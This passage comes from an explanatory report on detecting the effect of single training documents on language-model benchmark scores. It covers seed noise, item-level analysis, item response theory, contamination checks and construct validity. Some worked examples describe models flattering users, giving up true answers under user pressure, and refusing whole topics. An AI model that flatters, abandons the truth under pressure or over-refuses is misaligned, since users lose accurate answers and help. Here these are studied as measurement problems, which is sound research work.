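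The number of pairs of runs needed to find a ten-question effect differs greatly between the two versions of MMLU. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times that of one run. For the version with full answer texts, it is about 44 questions, close to the 37 in the example, so finding the effect would take about 150 pairs. For the version with letters, it is about 113 questions, which raises the requirement to 1,000 pairs. At the end of training, the standard deviation of one run on the full-text version was lower, at 0.12 points, which would reduce the requirement to about 45 pairs. So 110 pairs is a reasonable middle figure, but the number depends heavily on the model and on how the tester asks the questions.

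*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found the same inconsistency by testing pairs of seeds for significant differences. The number of pairs that differed significantly was higher than chance would predict on Natural Questions and lower on HellaSwag.

Averages over several benchmarks were less noisy in other experiments. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three copies of a 1.6-billion-parameter model shared the first 90% of their training and received different text for the rest. The standard deviation across the copies was 0.1 to 0.9 points on individual benchmarks and 0.1 points on the average of ten benchmarks. Three fully separate runs would presumably vary more. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs, also reports that performance was largely stable between seeds.

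Giving both models in a pair the same seed can reduce the noise further. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether 3-billion-parameter models benefit from first training on artificial strings of symbols. Across three seeds, models without this first stage averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Adding it raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points within each seed. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single pair could have given the wrong sign even with matched seeds.

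Most developers never measure seed noise on their large models, because each measurement requires another training run. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two 2026 comparisons, on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, that ran each method only once. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose estimating the noise from a single run, using the variation in scores between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. For a 1-billion-parameter model, scores on the science test ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints. The researchers trained 20 more models, half with different starting weights and half with different data orders. Scores on benchmarks with noisy late checkpoints also tended to vary more between these runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data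 order). Developers can therefore use one run to identify noisy benchmarks, though it would not reveal an occasional bad run like the one in the Greek experiment.

They also define a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, relative to the mean score. The signal-to-noise ratio predicted fairly well how often small models would rank corpora correctly. But those models were trained on entirely different corpora. If the corpora differed by only one document, the signal would be almost zero and the noise would be unchanged.

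Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduces noise, as does scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer instead of marking it right or wrong. Madaan and colleagues found that using probabilities raised the ratio of the mean score to its standard deviation from 52 to 348 on the usual version of MMLU. That ratio exaggerates the benefit, because a measure that hardly differed between good and bad models would also have a high ratio. Heineman and colleagues define signal in a way that avoids this problem.

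### A targeted probe of 40 questions

A tester who knows what the document is about can write questions about that subject. Suppose that a model trained without the document answers 10% of 40 such questions correctly, and a model trained with it answers 60%. Even without pairing, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 40 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.091

or 9.1 points. The 50-point change is about 5.5 standard errors, far more than the choice of questions or random answers would plausibly produce.

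If the same 40 questions were part of the 14,000-question test and nothing else changed, the model would answer 20 more questions correctly. The average would rise by 0.14 points, about half the standard deviation of the seed noise. Detecting the effect reliably from the average would take 28 pairs of runs.

The gap of 5.5 standard errors on the probe shows that these two models differ on the subject, but with only one pair of runs, a different seed might have produced the same gap without the document. With an effect this large, a few more runs may be enough to rule that out. Suppose the tester trains three models with the document and three without it, and all three with the document score higher than all three without it. If the document had no effect, each of the 20 possible sets of top three models would be equally likely, so this result would have a probability of 5%.

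Some targeted measures barely change between seeds, but others change a lot. In all three Greek runs, the typical reasoning was entirely in Greek, and its median length stayed between 132 and 152 words while accuracy varied by 7.7 points. The share of answers without the required final line is just as specific a measure, but it ranged from 3% to 41%. So the tester has to check how much a targeted measure varies between seeds rather than assume it is stable.

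Researchers also have to choose the questions before anyone sees the results. When 1,400 answers flip at random, about 700 improve, and someone could easily pick 40 of those that seem to share a theme.

Rare behaviors are hard to detect even with a probe aimed at them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that responds unsafely to 1% of test prompts and a change that halves this rate. Existing safety tests, with 250 to 2,100 prompts, would detect the improvement only 15% to 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 4,670 prompts for each model. The probe in the example needs only 40 questions because the document changes half of the answers.

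### When an experiment finds no difference

A single pair of runs will probably show no significant difference in the 14,000-question average, whether or not the document has an effect. Under the coin-toss assumption, the chance of a significant result is 5% if the document has no effect and about 6% if it adds ten correct answers. A nonsignificant result is therefore very weak evidence that the document has no effect.

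Researchers should therefore report a null result with its minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected. In *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of stored memories that different language models share, one intervention changed the main score by 0.009 on 172 test cases, which was not significant. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, so the result fits a small real effect at least as well as no effect. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) proposes that researchers who compare compressed models state this number before they run the test.

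Showing that a difference is negligible requires an equivalence test. The tester first sets a margin *m*, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests, then checks whether the data rule out both a loss of *m* or more and a gain of *m* or more. At the 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −*m* and +*m*.

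The statement that one book changes a score by less than 0.06 points is an equivalence claim of this kind. If one pair of runs in the example had shown a gain of exactly 0.06 points, the 90% interval would run from about −0.38 to +0.50 points, or from 53 fewer correct answers to 70 more. Showing with 80% power that the effect is smaller than 0.06 points in either direction would take about 170 pairs of runs, even if the book's true effect were zero.

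Researchers rarely meet this standard even when they compare two finished models, where seed noise does not arise. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had set a numerical margin in advance. From the flip rates in public test results, Singh calculates that MMLU would need 2,164 questions to certify equivalence within two points and 8,656 to certify it within one. These numbers are somewhat too low because the formula adds 0.84 standard errors for 80% power, as in an ordinary test. An equivalence test can fail on either side, so it needs 1.28, which raises the requirements to about 3,000 and 12,000 questions.

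A suitable margin also depends on the unit of data. Half a point would be strict for comparing two corpora but far too loose for a single document, since a model could go from 10% to 60% on the 40-question probe and its benchmark average would still move by less than a third of that margin.

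## What do single test questions show that the average hides?

Testers record a model's answer to every question before they calculate an average, so they can compare two models question by question without further testing. This comparison, called item-level analysis, reveals changes that cancel out in the average and shows which questions they affect. It does not show what caused them, and even models trained on identical data answer many questions differently.

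### Equal scores, different answers

Much of the evidence comes from compressed models, which developers usually defend by showing that accuracy has barely changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) also counted the answers that flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six compression methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than about two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

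Gains nearly match losses, even though on a four-option question any change to a right answer makes it wrong, and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model being less sure of its wrong answers. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered an MMLU question correctly, the gap in probability between its top two options averaged 0.76, compared with 0.43 when it answered wrongly. Compression shifts the probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers where the gap was small. In one compressed version, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of the right ones. Typically, more than a third of the wrong answers that change become right. Presumably any small change to a model's weights has much the same effect, including the change from training on one extra document.

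Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, taken from public test results. The median flip rate was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were equal, but some answers had flipped in 128 of them, and the median flip rate across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others. Exact ties are more likely on short tests like this one. The public results also include only models that someone chose to submit or that one vendor tested itself, so these rates do not describe compression in general.

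Models from different developers disagree more. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions, and models that scored above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38%. Unlike flip rates, these figures count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Models also disagreed when eight of them graded the essays from a study of reading lessons. The estimated benefit of the lessons ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the grader.

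Yang and Wang consider these differences systematic because every model received the same prompts and always chose its most probable answer. That rules out randomness in answering, but training is also random, so two copies of one model trained with different seeds would also have disagreed on some questions.

### How many answers a new seed changes

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained five sizes of BERT, an early language model, with ten seeds each. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave them 50 models per size for each task. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, two medium-large models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers to 8% of the questions, although their accuracies differed by 0.1 points. Models with different pretraining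 seeds disagreed on nearly 11%.

BERT is small and old, but these rates are close to the 10% assumed earlier for the 14,000-question benchmark, where the document added only ten correct answers. A tester who compared one model trained on the document with one trained without it would find many flips, nearly all of them due to the seed.

Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how often models of a given size answered each question correctly across seeds. This frequency estimates p_i, the probability in the averaging identity, and a document's effect on a question is the change in p_i. When they compared one BERT-Base model with one of the larger BERT-Large models, the larger model was worse on 4.5% of questions. After allowing for seed noise, they could establish only that larger models were worse on at least 1.2%. The largest models were worse than the smallest on at least 4% of questions,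 even though they were about ten points more accurate overall.

### Item response theory

Questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. Item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams, describes both properties. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a version with two numbers per question:

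P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. With a = 1, P is 0.73 for a model one unit above the difficulty and 0.98 for a model four units above it. With a = 2, P is 0.88 for a model one unit above the difficulty. Ho and colleagues used the same curve for their capability index, with whole benchmarks in place of questions.

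Nobody can observe these three quantities directly, so Hofmann and colleagues estimated them from the answers of 102 models on six benchmarks by finding values that made the observed right and wrong answers probable. A question gets a high b if few models answer it correctly, and a high a if strong models usually get it right and weak models usually get it wrong. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every θ and every b leaves the predictions unchanged.

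The formula assumes that one number, the model's ability, describes everything about the model that matters for the test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler version, with the same discrimination for every question, to 56 benchmarks. They warn that this assumption probably fails for some of these benchmarks. It also fails whenever a document changes a model's answers on one subject but not on others.

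Using the theory to shorten a test can make the test worse at detecting narrow training data, even as it improves the measurement of ability. The information a question gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), and Hofmann and colleagues choose the most informative questions for each model in turn. On MMLU, their method gave less noisy scores with fifty times fewer questions, and those scores better predicted results on another benchmark. The method rarely selects questions with low discrimination, many of which had wrong answer keys. But a question that a model can answer only if it has read one obscure page may also have low discrimination, because success on it has little to do with overall ability, so the method may leave it out too.

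### Differential item functioning

Test designers check for a related problem when they compare groups of people. A question shows differential item functioning if members of two groups with equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review the methods and note that the groups can be the conditions of an experiment. For language models, one group could be models trained with a document and the other models trained without it. In the notation above,

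ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b) + δg

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The indicator g is 1 for models trained with the document and 0 for the others, and δ is the document's effect on this question beyond any change in ability. The differential functioning is uniform if this effect is the same at every level of ability, but if the document also changes a, the effect varies with ability.

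In the gallium example, the blog post raised the chance of a correct answer about the melting point from 0.30 to 0.70 and lowered the chance for eka-silicon from 0.80 to 0.40. If the post left the model's ability unchanged, δ is +1.69 for the melting point, −1.79 for eka-silicon and zero for the other eight questions. The two effects cancel in the average but are visible in the δ values for each question.

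The Mantel–Haenszel procedure is a common way to estimate such effects. The tester sorts test-takers into bands with similar total scores, compares the two groups' odds of success on one question within each band, and combines the results. Logistic regression can also estimate them by predicting each answer from the total score and the group. Adding the product of score and group as a predictor shows whether the effect depends on ability.

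Both methods can match ability fairly only if some questions, which test designers call anchors, are unaffected by the difference between the groups. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions whose true effects are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the tester wrongly uses the last question as an anchor, the estimates become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the second group appears 0.8 units more able. The true and mistaken descriptions predict exactly the same answers, so more data of the same kind could not show which is correct.

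One remedy is to choose the scale that minimizes the total size of the effects. With equal discriminations, this sets the median effect to zero, which gives the right result in the example because most of the questions are unaffected. It is reasonable to assume that most questions are unaffected when the benchmark has 14,000 questions and the new data is a single document. But a new corpus may change most of the answers, and setting the median effect to zero would then count part of its effect as a change in general ability.

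Differential functioning can affect many of a test's questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares language models' answers to English questions with their answers to translations. On average, 31.8% of the MMLU questions and 48.3% of those in MGSM, a mathematics test, functioned significantly differently from the English originals. The study changed the language of the questions, not the training data, but it shows that testers can't simply assume their anchor questions are unaffected.

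In a controlled retraining experiment, the difference in p_i between the two sets of models is already the document's effect on performance on that question, so the tester doesn't have to match the models on ability. Matching tests whether the answer changed by more than the models' overall performance would predict. It can also remove some seed noise when a seed makes a model worse at everything.

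### Too few models and too many questions

An exam may have thousands of test-takers, but in a retraining experiment each trained model counts as only one, however often it answers.

There are also far more questions than models. If a tester checks 14,000 questions separately at the 5% level and the document has no effect, about 700 will appear significant. The number will be lower if every model answers many of the questions the same way, but false alarms can still far outnumber the ten or twenty questions that a document affects. The false alarms may also share a theme, since a seed that shifts a model towards answering "unknown", as in one of the Greek experiments, could produce many of them on logic questions.

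The strictest correction divides the 5% by the number of questions, which leaves a threshold of one in 280,000. Suppose that all the models trained with a document answer a question correctly and all those trained without it get it wrong. With n models on each side, the probability of this split by chance, given that half the models are right, is

1 / C(2n, n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n models from 2n. For three models on each side it is one in 20. For ten it is one in 184,756, which still misses the threshold, so the tester needs 11 on each side. That is for a document that turns certain failure into certain success, and smaller effects need many more runs.

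The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the questions it flags. If 40 questions all split perfectly, eight models on each side would be enough at a 5% limit. But most effects do not split the models perfectly. When Zhong and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT-Base and BERT-Large, it flagged no questions on which the larger models were worse, even with ten pretraining seeds per size. Their own method estimated that at least 1.2% of questions were affected, but it does not identify them, which is harder. A tester who groups the relevant questions before seeing any results can test the whole group once and avoid most of this difficulty.

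### Looking for leaked questions in finished models

Since retraining is expensive, researchers have tried to find the effects of training data by comparing existing models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) treats a leaked test question as a case of differential item functioning, because the question is unusually easy for models that saw it in training. Xiao and Cheng first grouped public models by whether a benchmark was released early enough to be in their training data.

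This did not work. In a set of 12 models, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no unexposed models for comparison. In a larger set of 69, the unexposed models were few, old and weak. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was positive or negative depending on how the researchers weighted the questions. Newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen a benchmark, so the researchers could not separate the effect of exposure from that of capability.

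They then compared each model's answers to the original questions with its answers to reworded versions. To check the method, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. These models' advantage on the original wording was 18.7 points larger than a clean model's. Two models fine-tuned only on a benchmark's legitimate training questions showed no such extra advantage. Comparing against a clean model was essential because the reworded questions could be harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even clean models did about 21 points worse on them for that reason.

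The method measures the gap between original and reworded questions across a whole test set. The smallest gap it could reliably detect ranged from 3.4 to 5.0 points, depending on the benchmark. On the 1,032 MMLU questions in the study, 3.4 points is about 35 questions, so one leaked question would go unnoticed. Rewording works well as a check for contamination because it detects memorized wording, but it reveals little about what an ordinary document taught. A document that teaches a model a fact should help equally with the original question and the reworded one, which leaves no gap.

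### Ceiling and floor effects

A question also reveals little if a model would almost certainly get it right anyway. The formula shows how much sensitivity is lost. For a small change in ability, the chance of a correct answer changes at the rate

slope = aP(1 − P)

With a = 1, this is 0.25 at P = 0.5. Four units above the question's difficulty, where P is about 0.98, it is 0.018, or 14 times smaller. But answers also become less random near the ceiling, where the standard deviation of one right-or-wrong answer, √(P(1 − P)), falls from 0.50 to 0.13. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of 3.8. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of that ratio, so a test at the ceiling needs 14 times as many questions to detect the same small change in ability.

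At the other end of the scale, the loss is the same for questions that require a free answer but much worse for multiple choice. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so the formula becomes

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Guessing keeps the noise high even though the slope is nearly zero. The table compares the two kinds of question for a = 1.

| Question | Ability minus difficulty | P | Slope | Noise of one answer | Slope divided by noise |
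|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Free answer | +4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Free answer | −4 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Four options | 0 | 0.63 | 0.188 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Four options | +4 | 0.99 | 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Four options | −4 | 0.26 | 0.013 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

A four-option question that is far too hard is about 13 times less sensitive than one of suitable difficulty. Small research models often face such questions. In *PolyPythias*, models of every size did no better than chance on several of the harder tests. When we find no effect of training data on such a test, we learn almost nothing about the data.

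The noise in the table comes only from individual answers, but a new seed can also raise or lower a model's overall ability. The flat part of the curve shrinks that variation as much as it shrinks the effect of the data, so the ratio between them stays the same. Adding questions would not improve that ratio either.

A ceiling also hides the gain from learning something true more than the loss from learning something false, because a nearly perfect score has little room to rise. The change in log-odds that the gallium post caused for the melting point would raise a chance of 0.98 by only 1.5 percentage points, while the change caused by the error about eka-silicon would lower it by about eight.

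If 2% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that knows every true answer scores about 98%. Training on a document that corrects a model's mistake on one of those questions lowers the model's score. As models improve, these questions make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Zhong and colleagues examined questions that their smallest models nearly always got right and their largest nearly always got wrong. Wrong or disputable keys were more common than usual among these questions, but some keys were correct, so bad keys don't explain every case in which a better model does worse.

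### Whether harder questions help

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months of their release, according to Ho and colleagues. They expect OpenAI's o1 and o3 models would both get almost every question right on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, although o3 is more capable. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate weaker models. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

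The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate for the same reason. Most of its early scores come from the flat lower end of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this made their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks too high. If models then improve quickly, scores may soon pass through the middle of the curve, where the test is most sensitive.

Developers respond to saturation by writing harder questions, which restore sensitivity to general ability by bringing P back towards the middle of the curve. Harder questions alone don't make a benchmark sensitive to narrow data, because a document can only affect questions that depend on what it teaches. For example, research-level mathematics problems can't be used to detect that a model now recommends storing gallium in aluminium cans.

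Harder questions may be less sensitive to a single fact. If solving a problem takes ten steps and a document helps with one of them, a model that fails at another step will still get the problem wrong. Difficulty does help when the question stays on the document's subject. A tester could ask for gallium's melting point without offering answer choices, or ask for a less familiar property from the same page.

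### Publishing every answer

All of these analyses need models' answers to individual questions, which developers seldom publish. Singh audited 16 claims about compressed models, and none came with question-level results for the tests it relied on. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release these results by default, together with the questions, the test conditions and the models' full responses. The accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions.

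The full responses matter because the scoring can be wrong. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's GSM8K responses, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Someone who saw only which answers were marked right or wrong could easily have mistaken this increase for an effect of training.

The OpenEval analyses first looked for weak questions by measuring each question's discrimination, the correlation between success on that question and the score on the rest of the test. The correlation was 0.84 for one MMLU question but close to zero or negative for others, which means that models with better overall scores did no better on them or even did worse. MMLU-Pro had a smaller proportion of weak questions than MMLU, as its designers intended, but many of its questions were already easy for the 72 newer models in the sample.

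They also found a test that partly measured something unintended. Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises, gives statements such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and asks what a particular wolf fears. If the test measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should not matter. But when they grouped questions by which models got them right, all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models apparently tended to answer with certain animals whatever the statements implied. Training data that made a model more likely to answer "wolf" could therefore change its score without affecting its ability to reason.

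In a similar analysis of MMLU-Pro, the main differences between models followed types of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recall, more than subjects, such as physics or psychology. The researchers used GPT-5 to help name these types and treated the names as exploratory. If the pattern holds, a summary based on these types could easily miss the effect of a document that improves a model's knowledge of one subject.

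Publishing test questions and answers puts more of them on the web, where they may end up in training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that a public record also makes known test questions easier for developers to filter out, and that outsiders can use the answers to look for contamination. The record helps prevent contamination only if developers actually filter their data. The paper also suggests keeping some questions secret, limiting access to registered researchers or delaying publication, but it acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work in practice.

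Another objection is cost. Evaluators already have the responses and don't need to run the models again, but they do have to convert, check and upload the files. Someone also has to pay for storage and maintenance over many years. These costs seem small compared with the cost of training even one more large model.

A tester can use OpenEval to prepare an experiment on a document, for instance by finding relevant questions that similar models answer correctly about half the time. It is less useful for measuring the document's effect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* does not analyze differential item functioning, and it cautions that models with shared training data or a common ancestor are not independent test-takers. The models in the archive also differ in size, training methods and billions of training documents, so a tester can't trace a changed answer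 to any one of these differences.

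## Do capability benchmarks measure what value-relevant data would change?

Suppose a small set of documents makes a model more willing to flatter its users. A tester could retrain the model hundreds of times, compare every answer on a physics benchmark, and still miss the change, because physics questions give the model no occasion to flatter anyone. More runs and questions reduce noise, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong attribute. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s under the name "construct validity."

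### The origins of construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute that psychologists assume people have and expect to affect their test results. Nobody can directly observe a construct such as anxiety or intelligence. It gets its meaning from what they call a nomological network, a set of laws connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe.

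Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. A test of academic ambition could produce the same correlation. But scores on this test also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, while they hardly correlate with social class or career aims. Of the two theories, only the one about anxiety predicts this whole pattern.

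People who disagree about the network will also disagree about the test. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that the test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it measures something else. Developers who test models for "harmlessness" face the same difficulty.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned these ideas into a procedure. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same construct correlate strongly, and discriminant evidence shows that measures of different constructs correlate less. To collect both, researchers measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one matrix. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers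 and teachers as an example of different methods. If teachers' ratings of children's honesty correlate more strongly with the same teachers' ratings of intelligence than with parents' ratings of honesty, the ratings probably depend more on the rater than on the children's honesty.

Messick's *Validity* (1987) treats all such evidence as support for a single judgment about what scores mean. A test can lack validity in two ways, which Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* calls construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A driving test with no traffic underrepresents driving skill. A mathematics test in difficult English has construct-irrelevant variance because it partly measures reading.

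Validity therefore belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies this point to AI. The same MMLU score may be good evidence that a model knows many facts without being evidence that it is honest about them. Reynolds connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald anyone has examined fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In the same way, an unchanged benchmark average fits both the hypothesis that some documents had no effect and the hypothesis that they changed the model only in situations the benchmark leaves out. Adding more questions of the same kind can't distinguish between these two hypotheses.

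### Maximum and typical performance

Cronbach's textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* distinguished tests of maximum performance, such as an arithmetic exam, from tests of typical performance, such as a questionnaire about punctuality. The first kind shows how well people do when they try their best, and the second shows how they usually behave. These can differ, since someone who is able to arrive on time may still be late most days.

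Typical performance is harder to test, because people can change how they act when they know what a test is for. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments that compared people's scores when they were told to answer truthfully with their scores when they were told to impress an employer. If a temporary influence like this changes scores a lot, the test is a poor guide to anyone's typical behavior.

For language models, the corresponding distinction is between capability and propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what a model can do and what it tends to do. Data about values, such as essays on candor or stories in which an assistant accepts being switched off, may mainly change what a model does when it has several options. But each question on a capability benchmark has only one right answer, so the model may answer just as it did before.

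Some test formats don't let a model decline to answer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, scored multiple-choice reasoning questions by taking the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Training data that made a model much more willing to admit ignorance could not have changed its score by leading it to decline more questions.

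Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the distinction mathematically. In item response theory, more ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. They therefore give each question a band of suitable values, from *l* to *u*:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

P is the probability of success, θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The steepness, a, is greater for narrow bands, and A scales the result so that P reaches 1 in the middle of the band. If the band has no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

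One of their examples is a model that prefers red and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Suppose new training data moves θ by one unit from the middle of the band, with a basic steepness of 1. If the band extends one unit on each side, the chance of success falls from 1 to 0.57. If it extends four units, the chance falls only to 0.99. On most exam questions the band is presumably very wide, or the tendency plays no part, so the same change in the model would barely affect the chance of success.

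Because factors other than a model's tendencies dominate the results of typical tests, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 easy questions for each of four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They then gave 12 models standing instructions that pushed each tendency to one of seven levels. In most cases, the measured tendency had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. Instructions leave a model's weights unchanged, so its behavior can vary widely while its underlying knowledge stays the same. But the experiment didn't change any training data, so it can't show that documents have such effects.

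### When tendencies affect capability scores

The two kinds of test are not completely separate, because tendencies seem to affect ordinary benchmark scores slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also examined six existing benchmarks that were not designed with these tendencies in mind, including questions from the SAT and LSAT admissions exams. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, using ratings of the abilities each question demands, and then added ratings of the tendencies it calls for. They measured the program's accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Adding the tendency ratings improved accuracy by 0.0015 on new questions from the same benchmarks, which was not significant, and by 0.019 on benchmarks the program had not seen. The second gain was significant and appeared in 10 of 12 models.

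Data can have a larger effect if it makes a model stop trying to answer. Documents that taught a model to refuse anything involving toxic substances could lower its chemistry score without removing any chemistry knowledge. In one of the Greek fine-tuning experiments, a shift towards answering "unknown" similarly lowered accuracy on logic problems. Answering habits can affect people's test scores too. Cronbach and Meehl cite a data-interpretation test that was supposed to measure reasoning, but its scores also depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" instead of "certainly true".

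A changed capability score can therefore be the first sign of a changed tendency, though the score alone won't identify it.

### Honesty depends on knowledge

Honesty is harder to classify, because whether a statement is honest depends on what the model has learned. A false statement may be a lie or a mistake, and a test that only counts true statements can't distinguish the two.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions while under pressure to give false answers, for instance because the user insists on them. Suppose also that the model never gives a true answer when it doesn't know the answer. The table compares the model before and after further training.

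| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer the model knows | 60 | 80 |
| Share of those it answers truthfully under pressure | 90% | 70% |
| True answers out of 100 | 54 | 56 |

The score rises by two points even though the model now abandons correct answers under pressure three times as often. Someone who read the score as a measure of honesty would draw the wrong conclusion about the training data.

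*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) recommends separately measuring any knowledge a test requires and adjusting the scores for it. The tester could first ask every question neutrally, then apply pressure only on the questions the model answered correctly. The safest comparison of the two versions of the model would use only the 60 questions that both answer correctly, assuming the model has forgotten none of them. The model may have learned the 20 new facts less firmly and so give them up more easily under pressure, which would look like a loss of honesty.

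### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Recent models differ greatly in what they do when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience. A model's guessing rate on this test is how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

Imagine two models that each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 50, the first gives 30 wrong answers and declines 20 times, while the second gives 5 wrong answers and declines 45 times. Right-or-wrong marking gives both a score of 50. In practice, this marking favors guessing, because some guesses are right. If a set of documents moved a model from the first pattern to the second, its average score might not change, or might fall a little.

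But the guessing rate depends on ability as well as propensity. A model may answer despite low confidence, or because it has high confidence in a wrong answer. In the second case, it lacks the ability to estimate its own accuracy. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues provide some evidence that propensity matters too, because instructions alone changed how readily most models answered questions beyond their knowledge. Models from different developers also differ throughout their training, so we can't attribute a difference in their guessing rates to any particular unit of data.

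Artificial Analysis includes a measure of this kind in its overall index. So an aggregate score can reflect a change in a tendency if it includes a suitable test that scores wrong answers differently from refusals.

### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

Few benchmark designers check validity as thoroughly as Cronbach and Meehl wanted. Bean and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 for language model benchmarks. They used GPT-4o mini to screen the 2,189 results, then had 29 experts check the remaining 522. The experts kept 445 and assessed them with a standard questionnaire.

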